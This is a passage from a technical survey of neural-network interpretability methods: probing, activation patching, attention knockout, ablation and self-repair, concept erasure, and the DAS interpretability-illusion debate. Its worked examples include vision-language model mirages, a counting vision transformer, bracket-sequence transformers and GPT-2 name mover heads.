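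Ben-Levi and colleagues themselves call the two kinds of mirage a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work, although their abstract states the distinction more confidently. Their probes predict only *whether* an answer is mirage-like. To show that the model has constructed a false picture, a researcher would need to find out what the picture shows. An experiment discussed earlier, in which a vision-language model's activations moved towards an object it was told to imagine, suggests that this is possible in principle. The following controls would help decide whether it happens in mirages:

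- Train a probe on real slides to distinguish kidney from heart tissue, freeze it, and apply it to questions without slides, before the model has written any of its answer. It should predict which tissue the model will name, and do so better than a strong classifier that sees only the question.
- Train a second probe on written descriptions of the same tissues. If it predicts the mirages just as well, the model may only have inferred the word "kidney" from the text. Visual content should resemble the effect of a real slide more closely than that of a description.
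- Run the same questions through the language model from which the vision-language model was built, before anyone trained it on images. A state that already exists there can't depend on visual training.
- Copy the suspected content from a run with a real heart slide into a run without a slide. The model should switch from kidney to heart and also change the visual details it describes. Copying unrelated activations of the same size shouldn't have this effect.

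The timing in the first of these controls is important because, without an image, the activations before the answer depend only on the text and are the same every time the researcher repeats the question. If the model says "kidney" in one run and "heart" in the next, the difference comes from the random choice of words. The researcher therefore needs many different questions, with different likely answers, instead of many answers to one question.

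### Filling in a likely image

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues offered an explanation of mirages that starts from how models learn. During training, a vision-language model sees a question *Q* and an image *V*, and has to predict the answer *A*. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss of H(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question. The best model that uses it has a loss of H(*A* | *Q*, *V*). The difference is

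H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information the image adds. Suppose the correct answer to a certain yes/no question is "no" for 90% of images. The uncertainty is then only about 0.47 bits, so looking at the image can't reduce the loss by more than that. Training does reward the model for using the image, but not by much.

The training data also contain no questions with missing or unrelated images. The loss is therefore the same whatever the model does in these cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by imputation, which means replacing a missing value with a likely one. Its answer is then an average over the images that usually accompany such a question:

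P(*a* | *q*, no image) = Σ P(*a* | *q*, *v*) × P(*v* | *q*),

where the sum is over all images *v*. If one kind of image is much more common than the rest, the result is close to the answer for that image. This could explain why mirages in medicine are often alarming. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases far more often than it said "normal". Collections of medical images tend to contain noteworthy cases.

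The account doesn't show that a model has an imagined picture inside it. If the model has learned the right probabilities, the sum on the right equals P(*a* | *q*), the probability of the answer given the question. A model that has learned "questions like this usually have the answer *kidney*" gives the same answers as one that imagines a slide and then describes it. Imputation is an assumption in the paper, and the models' answers can't be used to distinguish it from ordinary prediction from text.

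The training remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projection to match each question with its correct image among five candidates. The second trains small additions to the language model on 3,000 questions, each shown in turn with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong one of a similar kind, and a wrong one from another domain. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

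Ahmed and colleagues tested this on ten models, some of them trained several times with different random seeds. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell in all 15 cases, from 45–88% to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds, the results were:

| Input | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank image: mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another domain: mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
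| Wrong image of a similar kind: mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image: refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

An AI judge scored the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many of them as mirages. The refusals are a drawback, and their rate varied from 3.5% to 25% between seeds of the same model.

The type of training example made a large difference. In separate experiments with only the second stage, training on correct and blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still produced them for 92% of wrong images. It had learned to recognise a blank image but not to check whether an image fits the question. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall mirage rate at 77%.

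TIDE's success doesn't confirm the imputation account, since a model that answers purely from text could learn to decline in the same way. But even before the training, a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal state at the point where it begins its answer could rank valid inputs above invalid ones in up to 83% of comparisons. The model therefore had information that something was wrong with the image and often answered anyway, so a signal at one site that a concept is absent does not rule out an answer that treats it as present.

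### The hand area after amputation

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem when studying people who have lost an arm. The brain's body map has an area for the hand, and amputation removes that area's usual input. To find out what the area responds to afterwards, researchers often tested other body parts and assigned each spot in the area to the part that produced the strongest response. The results suggested that body parts next to the hand on the map, such as the face, had taken over the hand area.

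This method can appear to show a takeover when nothing has changed. Suppose a spot responds with strength 10 to the hand, 1 to the lips and 0.5 to the feet, before and after the amputation. If researchers test only the lips and feet, they will assign the spot to the lips.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three people before a planned amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The participants moved their lips and individual fingers, and after surgery they tried to move the missing fingers. The patterns of activity for the fingers remained very similar. A decoder trained on scans from before the amputation could identify which missing finger a participant was trying to move, and activity during lip movements did not spread into the hand area.

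The study had only three participants, but it compared each person with their own earlier scans, which avoids the main weakness of studies that begin after the amputation. The results are strong evidence against a large-scale takeover of the hand area in these participants. They don't show that the area still receives sensations from a hand, because trying to move a missing finger also involves the brain's own movement commands.

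## Following information that moves inside the network

In a transformer, information about a concept often enters at one position and affects the output from another, so whether a position matters depends on the layer. Researchers can trace the route by repeating tests at every layer and position and noting where the results change.

In the invented network from the example about Anna's trip, a head in layer 5 copies the city from the position of "Paris" to the final position. Suppose the donor prompt says "Rome" instead. Copying the donor's state at the city's position changes the answer to "Italian" after any of the first four layers, but has no effect after layer 5 or later. Copying the donor's state at the final position changes the answer only after layer 5 or later. This pattern shows that the information must have moved in layer 5.

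Attention knockout checks this directly by blocking the connection between two positions. Each head computes a query vector *q* and a key vector *k* for every position. How much position *t* draws on position *s* depends on how well the query at *t* matches the key at *s*:

weight = softmax(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ ÷ √*d*),

where *d* is the length of these vectors and the softmax makes all the weights for *t* add up to 1. To block the connection, the researcher replaces its score with minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow to fill the gap. In Anna's network, blocking the connection from the final position to "Paris" ruins the answer in layer 5 and makes no difference in any other layer.

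Patching and blocking show where and when information moved but not what it was, which a probe can help identify. In this network, a country probe that also works on cities it wasn't trained on should succeed at the final position only from layer 9 on, because that position holds only the city until then.

### A network that counts objects

Information takes more complicated routes than this in real networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, traced one in a 12-layer vision transformer that they had trained to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten. Besides the image patches, the network has a CLS token, an extra position that corresponds to no part of the image. The classifier reads the answer from this position. The network counted perfectly on both training and test images.

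Their main example used two images, one with objects A and B and one with only A. They ran six patching experiments, which consisted of three swaps, each done in both directions:

- **Object B and the empty space in its place.** Copying B into the image without it changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty space over B changed it from 2 to 1, but only in early layers.
- **Object A, which is in both images.** In the middle layers, copying A's state from the two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed 2 to 1.
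- **The CLS token.** Copying it changed the answer only in the final layers.

They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single position.

| Site | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object A: patching | No effect | Changes the count | No effect |
| Object positions: probe accuracy | Low | Rising, still weak | Over 90% |
| CLS token: patching | No effect | No effect | Changes the count |
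| CLS token: probe accuracy | Low | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The result for object A is the most surprising, because A looks the same in both images. But by the middle layers, attention has mixed information from the rest of the image into A's position, so the state at that position depends on whether B is there.

The weak probe accuracy at these positions is consistent with the patching result. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A state that meant "there is at least one other object" would be enough to change the answer but not to identify the exact count. Training on only 750 images may also have lowered the probes' accuracy.

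Experiments with more objects suggest that these states hold something less precise than the total. Huang and Chang took a rectangle's state from an image with three objects and copied it into an image with only the rectangle. This raised the answer from 1 to 2 in the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3. Copying the rectangle's state from an image with four objects also raised the answer to 2. Adding the state of one square raised it to 3 in the seventh and eighth layers, but adding the states of two squares never raised it to 4.

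In the final layers, the object positions hold a leftover copy of the count. In the last layer this copy can't affect the output, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. The object positions lose their effect even before that layer, which is more informative. In the four-object example, patching them did nothing from the tenth layer on.

The CLS token is harder to interpret because the count is readable there in the middle layers, yet patching it has no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token from the object positions. If so, later layers would replace the patched count with the image's own, and the patch would fail even though the CLS token does carry the count. A researcher could test this with attention knockout, by patching the CLS token in a middle layer and then blocking its attention to the other positions in all later layers. If the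 answer then changes to match the patched count, the count was usable. If it doesn't, later layers probably don't use the count in the form it has there.

The study covers 20 image pairs and one trained model, and Huang and Chang call their account of the route preliminary. The shapes also lined up exactly with the image patches, unlike real objects.

### Blocking one connection

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used attention knockout in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers, with two layers of one head each, on sequences of nested brackets such as "( [ { } ] )". To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It could also track depth, the number of brackets currently open.

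In the second layer, over 98% of the attention at a closing bracket went to the matching opening bracket. When the researchers blocked this connection, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random connection reduced it by only 1.4 points. These are averages over four models with 20 to 40 types of bracket. With the connection to the matching bracket blocked, accuracy was between 2% and 5%, about what a model would get by guessing the type.

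This is strong evidence that the connection is necessary, although the random control is easy to pass. If one connection has 98% of the attention, a random one has almost none, so removing the random one changes very little.

Patching gave a matching result. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and then restored the original state at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring it afterward fully recovered the answer. They note that full recovery was guaranteed after that point because the rest of the computation depends only on the restored state. The lack of effect earlier is more informative, because it means the bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

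A linear probe explained 71–89% of the variation in depth in the same four models, but removing the probe's direction from the residual stream didn't reduce accuracy. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models encode depth but don't use it for prediction.

An ablation at this site can't support this conclusion. The probes were trained on the output of the final layer, and the direction appears to have been removed there too. By then, the attention that finds the matching bracket has already run. The ablation shows that the output step doesn't need depth, but not whether attention used depth earlier.

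Their follow-up suggests that attention may use something of this kind. They edited the second layer's queries and keys to remove directions that the probes had found. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 with 32. They infer that these directions help determine where attention goes.

But this result probably isn't about depth, since the depth probe finds only one direction. The others presumably come from another probe, which predicted how far apart two brackets are in the nesting. The follow-up also didn't compare this with removing random directions, and the vectors have only 64 dimensions. In the residual stream, removing 8 random dimensions reduced accuracy by 0.485, so removing that many may do damage whatever they contain. It is therefore still unclear whether these models use depth. A researcher could test this by training a depth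 probe on the states that enter the second layer, removing its direction there, and comparing the effect with that of removing single random directions.

Training the same network again can produce a different route. One additional bracket model reached similar accuracy using the first layer's attention. Sharma and colleagues also trained four models to match a verb to its subject in simple sentences. In three of them, blocking the connection from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information went through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the connection in both layers. So if blocking a connection has no effect, the information may have taken another route, or later components may have made up for the loss, which is known as self-repair.

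### When a patch stops working

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how deep in an image classifier a researcher can still undo a visual cue's effect by changing the cue's own positions. They used two datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. UrbanCars shows cars with two misleading cues, the background and an added object.

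For each image, they made a second version without the cue by replacing backgrounds with ones of the opposite type and deleting the additional objects. They kept only the cues whose removal lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5. They then copied the states at the cue's positions from the run on the second version into the run on the original image, one layer at a time.

Let *z* be the score of the predicted class for the original image, *z*₋ its score for the version without the cue, and *z*ₗ its score after the replacement at layer *l*. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

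*W*ₗ = (*z* − *z*ₗ) ÷ (*z* − *z*₋).

Suppose "waterbird" scores 5 on water and 3 on land. If the replacement lowers the score to 3.2 at layer 4, *W*₄ is 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9. If it lowers the score only to 4.8 at layer 9, *W*₉ is 0.1.

Locality measures where the two runs differ. If *a*ₗ(*u*) is the length of the difference between their vectors at position *u*, then

*L*ₗ = (sum of *a*ₗ(*u*) over the cue's positions) ÷ (sum of *a*ₗ(*u*) over all positions).

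If the differences add up to 30 at the cue's positions and 10 elsewhere, locality is 0.75. Locality does not measure whether the differences affect the answer.

Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in once withdrawability is at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer they tested to 1 at the last.

| Dataset | Network | Cues that locked in | Median depth (middle half) |
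| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

The cue stays in the image throughout the experiment. The researchers replace its traces at one layer, and only at the cue's own positions, after earlier layers have processed the cue and passed information about it elsewhere. Its influence should therefore be expected to persist, even though the effect is described in the paper's subtitle as classifiers using cues after they are removed. The main finding is where local control is lost, which is usually a little past the middle of the network.

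In the vision transformer, local control has to disappear eventually because the replacement never includes the CLS token. The classifier reads only that token after the last layer, so withdrawability there must be zero. In the experiment, it already falls to near zero around the seventh of twelve layers.

The result for ResNet-50 is more surprising because this convolutional network averages its final features over all positions, so the background's positions contribute directly to the answer. For control to stay lost until the end of the network, at least 80% of the background's effect would have to come from the positions covered by the bird. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

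Wang and Lu also report that locality declined before withdrawability in 80–89% of cases. Their thresholds could account for much of this. They count locality as having declined once it loses half its initial value, but withdrawability only once it falls to 0.2. If both fell from 1 to 0 at the same rate, locality would still be counted as declining first every time.

The depth of lock-in also depends on how much of the image the researcher replaces. Replacing a wider area around the cue delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. A different replacement background gave broadly similar depths for 2,312 images, with a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11, or one to two layers. As controls, Wang and Lu replaced random regions or swapped one water background for another. Neither produced the same pattern.

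They then trained a small module to reconstruct what the states would be without the cue, so that it could correct the classifier without a second image. For 83–91% of the cues that locked in, the correction worked best before lock-in. However, they had trained the module only at layers before lock-in, which gives those layers an advantage.

### When the source changes

A single sentence in a prompt can change where a model gets its answer from. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave language models prompts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompt then says to swap the items in boxes R and S, and asks what is in box R. A model could update its records of both boxes as soon as it processes the swap, or it could keep the original records and look up box S instead of box R when it reaches the question.

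The researchers used 300 examples in Gemma-2-9B, changing either the boxes or the object in the prompt and patching one position and layer at a time. The object's identity went directly from the word "sock" in the second sentence to the end of the prompt. Information about which boxes were involved mattered mainly from the swap sentence onwards. This supports the second account, because if the model had updated its record of box R, the sock's identity should have reached the answer through the positions that mention this box after the swap.

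They also compared patching the full stop after the swap with patching the colon at the end of the prompt. Patching the full stop affected the answer only for the box in the original question, while patching the colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. This is weaker evidence, because patching late layers at the end of a prompt always has a large effect.

To find the heads involved, Oh and Demberg used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. They identified 38 of the model's 672 heads. When they replaced the contributions of all other heads with averages, the model got 89% of answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when they kept random sets of 38 heads instead. Guessing among three objects would give 33%.

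One group of these heads seems to carry a pointer, meaning information about where to look. The researchers took a donor prompt whose answer was in the first sentence and copied only this group's attention weights into the original run. The score for "rabbit", the object in the original prompt's first sentence, rose by 6.79, so the heads had passed on the answer's location rather than the donor's object.

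The control used a donor with different objects but the answer in the same place. The score for the donor's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. This control is weak because "egg" doesn't appear in the original prompt, so copying attention weights could hardly have produced it.

They then tested whether these heads find the right entry by matching queries to keys. They averaged the queries and keys for each list entry over many prompts, then used the differences between these averages to shift a head from one entry to another. In Gemma-2-9B, the most-attended entry changed to the new one in 47% of cases when they shifted the query and 31% when they shifted the keys. It changed in only 12% when they shifted both, as expected if the two have to match. A random shift changed it in 6%.

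The pattern was weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In two Llama models, shifting the query had little effect, and the effects of shifting both no longer cancelled out. So even if all four models look up the swapped entry in a similar way, researchers can't assume that the same vectors carry the pointer in each.

The prompts were simple, with one-word objects and usually a single swap, though the token-level results held up with more boxes and an additional swap. A claim about where the model gets information may hold for only some prompts. Here, the model should get the contents of box R from the first sentence when there is no swap and from the second when there is one, although the question is the same.

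### Routes that single-site tests miss

Probing each site separately can also miss a route. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) gives an example in which *c* is 0 or 1 and *r* is a random bit. One connection carries *r*, and the other carries *c* XOR *r*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither value reveals *c* alone, but the next component recovers *c* by combining them.

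A probe on either connection alone gets 50% accuracy, which is chance, while a nonlinear probe on both can get 100%. If a researcher probes one site at a time, the concept seems to disappear in one layer and come back in the next.

Venkatesh and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this. Information about *c* flows along a connection *E* if there is some set *S* of other connections at the same step, possibly empty, for which

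I(*c*; *E* | *S*) > 0.

*E* must provide information about *c* when the values in *S* are already known. Knowing *r* makes *c* XOR *r* informative about *c*, and vice versa, so both connections count.

The researcher has to consider every possible set *S*. Checking the other connections one at a time misses *c* if two connections carry random bits *r*₁ and *r*₂ and a third carries *c* XOR *r*₁ XOR *r*₂. If every value is duplicated, checking all the others together also misses *c*, because a connection adds nothing to its copy. With 20 connections, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets to check for each one. The definition does guarantee that if the output depends on *c*, an unbroken path of connections that meet it runs from the input to the output.

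The definition also counts the connection that carries *r*, although *r* was not computed from *c*. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this because their method relies only on observing the system, which cannot distinguish the role of *r* from that of *c* XOR *r*.

Patching can tell them apart, but only with the right donor run. The table shows how often the output changes.

| Patched site | Donor: other *c*, new *r* | Donor: same *c*, new *r* | Donor: other *c*, same *r* |
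| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* | Half the time | Half the time | Never |
| *c* XOR *r* | Half the time | Half the time | Always |
| Both | Always | Never | Always |

With a new *r*, patching either site alone changes the output half the time. The same happens when the donor has the same *c*, so a researcher who doesn't test such a donor could mistake the change for an effect of the concept. Only patching both sites transfers *c* reliably.

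In a trained network, *r* would more likely be another property of the input, such as the wording of a question. Matched prompts usually keep the wording the same, as in the last column. A researcher would then find only *c* XOR *r* and might report it as the site of the concept. But if the wording changed, the same value of *c* XOR *r* would indicate the opposite value of *c*.

An exact XOR is an extreme case. The counting transformer showed a milder version, in which copying two object positions raised the count further than copying one. To find such routes, a researcher can start with a large patch, since replacing the states at all positions after a given layer always gives the donor's answer. The researcher can then leave positions out of the patch, one at a time and in groups, and see which omissions change the answer back.

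### The same concept through two channels

These tests can also show whether information about a concept reaches the same site from two different inputs. Suppose a vision-language model gets a dog's breed from a photo in one run and from a caption in another. The early sites must differ, because the photo and the caption occupy different positions, but the two routes may meet later.

To find out, a researcher could train a probe to read the breed from the network's state at the last position of the question. The probe would be trained on runs with photos and tested on runs with captions, then the reverse. Success in both directions would suggest a common format. The researcher could then copy the state at this position from a run with a photo of a poodle into a run with a caption about a labrador. If the answer changes to "poodle", later layers use the state in the same way for both channels.

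The two runs should also use different questions about the dog, because a late patch might transfer only the finished answer. If the donor run uses a question about the breed's name and the other run uses one about the breed's country of origin, a patch that carries the breed should produce the poodle's country instead of the word "poodle". Blocking attention to the photo or the caption, one layer at a time, would show at which layers information leaves each of them. A patch in the middle layers could fail simply because information leaves one at a later layer than the other.

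Knowledge from the weights can compete with the prompt in a similar way. If a story says that Marseille is in Italy, the model may answer questions about the city with "Italian", although its weights connect Marseille with France. The researcher can then block attention to the word "Italy". If the answer goes back to "French", the prompt had only overridden the stored fact, not erased it. A researcher who tested only the story would have traced the route from the word "Italy" and missed the one from the weights.

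## Removing or replacing internal activations

Altering the input affects every site in a network. A researcher can instead change an internal activation to test one site, leaving everything before it intact. Later components still respond to the change, which can hide the network's reliance on that site. Replacing the activation can also give the site an influence over the output that it doesn't normally have.

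### How a backup hides a site

Suppose we add a backup unit G to the dog-or-cat network. Like F, G is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, but the output step uses G only when F is zero. The table shows the network's accuracy on photos after different ablations.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| F set to zero | 100% |
| G set to zero | 100% |
| F and G both set to zero | 50% |
| F set to its average over many photos | 100% |
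| F set to its value for a random photo | 50% |
| F set to zero, with G's contribution to the output frozen | 50% |

A researcher who removes only F or only G will conclude that neither matters. Setting F to its average is the same as removing it, because dogs and cats are equally common and the average is zero. Replacing F's value with one from a random photo does reveal its role. F is then +1 or −1, so the output step never uses G, and the answer is wrong half the time. The researcher can also reveal F's role by removing F while freezing G's contribution at zero, its level in the intact run.

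These remedies are harder to apply in a large network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 possible groups of three. The backup may consist of more than three heads. The researcher also has to compare any large group with random groups of the same size.

Freezing all later components measures only a site's direct effect, which is what the site itself adds to the answer's score. In the example about Anna's trip, the head that copies the city affects the answer only through later layers. With those layers frozen, removing the head would not change the score, even though the network can't answer without it.

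### Evidence for self-repair

Comparing the direct effect with the result of an ordinary ablation gives a measure of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) writes it as

change in score ≈ −direct effect + self-repair.

If a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 3, the other components have made up for 2.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, where name mover heads copy the right name to the output in the sentences about Ann and Tom. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences. The gap between the right and wrong names' scores shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over much of the copying. Heads that normally lower the right name's score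 also lowered it less.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar with whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave Chinchilla 7B factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for another prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more as a result. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backups, doesn't explain this, because the model was trained without it.

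Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested self-repair on ordinary text by removing single heads from several families of models, because narrow sets of prompts might have exaggerated the effect. Self-repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcompensated for the loss. They traced part of it to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step enlarges everything that remains, which restored up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head.

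The amount of self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* followed one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads as the model was fine-tuned on sentences like these. Self-repair for that head grew roughly linearly until it changed abruptly. A researcher who ablates the same head before and after fine-tuning may therefore mistake a change in its backups for a change in the head itself.

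### Backups and counterweights

A component can make up for part of the loss when another is removed, even if it isn't a dedicated backup. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds, so together they contribute 3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron follows the same rule and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, which looks like self-repair.

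In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of its preference for the right verdict. They then varied these core neurons in small steps and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict at each step.

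A backup like G would contribute nothing until the core's signal disappeared, whereas a counterweight's contribution would change in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 responded reliably. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the core's signal on. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings of the core predicted the responses at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

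The evidence for counterweights in this task is good, but the 52 are little guide to how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues only considered directions whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, and only tested one kind of question with a one-word answer. In GPT-2 small, the same rule held for seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a response that is harder to fit into this account. When the study removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so and backup heads contributed more, as expected. But when it removed only what the retrieval heads passed directly to the backup heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The earlier increase must therefore have come from changes in other components,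 which measuring the direct connection alone would have missed.

Even if every backup turned out to be a counterweight, ablation would still be the wrong measure for some questions. In the example with the head and the neuron, the output does lose 3 without the head. But that drop underestimates what the head itself contributes, because it includes a correction that another component makes.

### What zero, mean and resampled ablation do

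Zero is not a neutral value for most neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value *v* on a common scale, which they call the dose:

dose = (*v* − midpoint) ÷ (original value − midpoint).

The midpoint here is 4. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value for the opposite verdict. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4) ÷ (5 − 4) = −4. The researcher wanted to remove the signal for "true" but has instead inserted a signal for "false" at four times the normal strength. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +4, which makes the original signal four times as strong.

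The average over many statements might be close to 4, which gives a dose of about 0 for this pair. But using the average fails for pairs with similar activations. If another pair has values of 4.7 and 4.3, the midpoint is 4.5, and an average of 4 gives a dose of −2.5 on the true statement. Resampled ablation copies a value from another input, so the dose depends on which input is used. If that input has the same value, nothing changes.

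In the toy network, replacing F's value with zero or the average hid its role, while using the value from a random donor revealed it. In Ahmad and colleagues' task, substituting the midpoint of a matched pair removes the signal most cleanly. However, researchers can compute this midpoint only after choosing a neuron or direction, and only for inputs that differ in the concept and little else. For whole components, it makes sense to report resampled ablation alongside at least one other type of ablation, and to state how often the donor had the same value of the concept.

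### Erasing a concept that later layers recover

A researcher can also try to erase all information about a concept from the activations, rather than remove a component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the direction it used, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than chance. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

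Erasing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced BERT's accuracy from about 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to about 90%. But erasing information about whether a word begins a phrase had no effect on accuracy, although a probe could detect this property well above chance.

They also erased properties in one layer and trained new probes on later layers, which in some cases could predict the property again. This can happen because linear erasure only guarantees that no linear probe can find the concept in the erased layer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For example, suppose an activation is −1 or +1 for nouns, and −3 or +3 for verbs. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe learns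 nothing. But a feed-forward layer can compute the activation's absolute value, which is 1 for nouns and 3 for verbs, and a linear probe on the next layer can then separate them perfectly.

A later layer may also compute the concept again from its source. In Anna's network, a researcher could erase every trace of the country from the final position after layer 9, but the city would still be there, and any later layer that connects Paris with France would restore the country. *LEACE* also describes a way to erase the concept from every layer's output before the next layer uses it. This prevents most recovery, but the repeated changes may also remove other information.

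If erasing a concept has no effect on the output, the network may not use the concept, or it may have recovered it after the erasure. Training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on later layers can help distinguish these cases. If the probes detect the concept, the erasure doesn't show whether the network needs it.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Removal tends to miss sites that matter. Patching along a single direction can have the opposite problem, as a small example shows. Suppose a site has two activations, *h* = (*u*, *d*). The value *u* equals the concept *c*, which is +1 or −1, but no later component reads it. The value *d* is always 0, but later components would respond if it changed. The concept reaches the output by another route, as *m* = *c*, and the output is the sign of

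*m* + 2*d*.

Let *c* be +1, so *h* = (1, 0), and take a donor with *h* = (−1, 0). Copying all of *h* from the donor leaves *d* at 0, so the output remains +1. This correctly shows that the site has no influence.

Now the researcher patches only along the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. To do this, they measure how far each activation extends along *v*, and add the difference:

new *h* = *h* + (*h*_donor·*v* − *h*·*v*)*v*.

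The original activation has a component of 1/√2 along *v* and the donor has −1/√2, so the difference is −√2. Multiplying it by *v* gives (−1, −1), and the new activation is (0, −1). The output is now the sign of 1 − 2, which is −1. The patch flipped the answer at a site that never affects it when the network runs unpatched. This happened because the patch turned a difference in *u*, which varies with the concept, into a change in *d*, which affects the output.

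Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and they looked for it in GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, the model has to track whether the right name came first or second. Earlier work suggested that a group of heads passes this information to the name movers, and that the feed-forward layer in between plays almost no part.

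Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the information. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The illusion is likely to occur in feed-forward layers. The layer they studied has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. They split the trained direction into the part that later computation reads and the part it ignores. The table shows what percentage of the score gap between the two names each patch removed, on sentences with new names and wording. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

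| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at the site | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that is read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, all patches except the last agree. "Read" there means read by the three name movers, because the later layers together ignore no direction in the stream. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and patching everything has the opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that DAS can succeed at a site without finding anything the network learned to do there.

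The illusion may also explain why ROME could edit facts at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL work much like a change along a single direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the edits had almost no effect. ROME may therefore have worked by creating a new route through a layer that never held the fact.

### The reply and what remains disputed

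Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, deny that these directions are illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations nearly always vary along directions that later layers ignore, so it is normal in distributed representations for a direction to depend partly on such variation.

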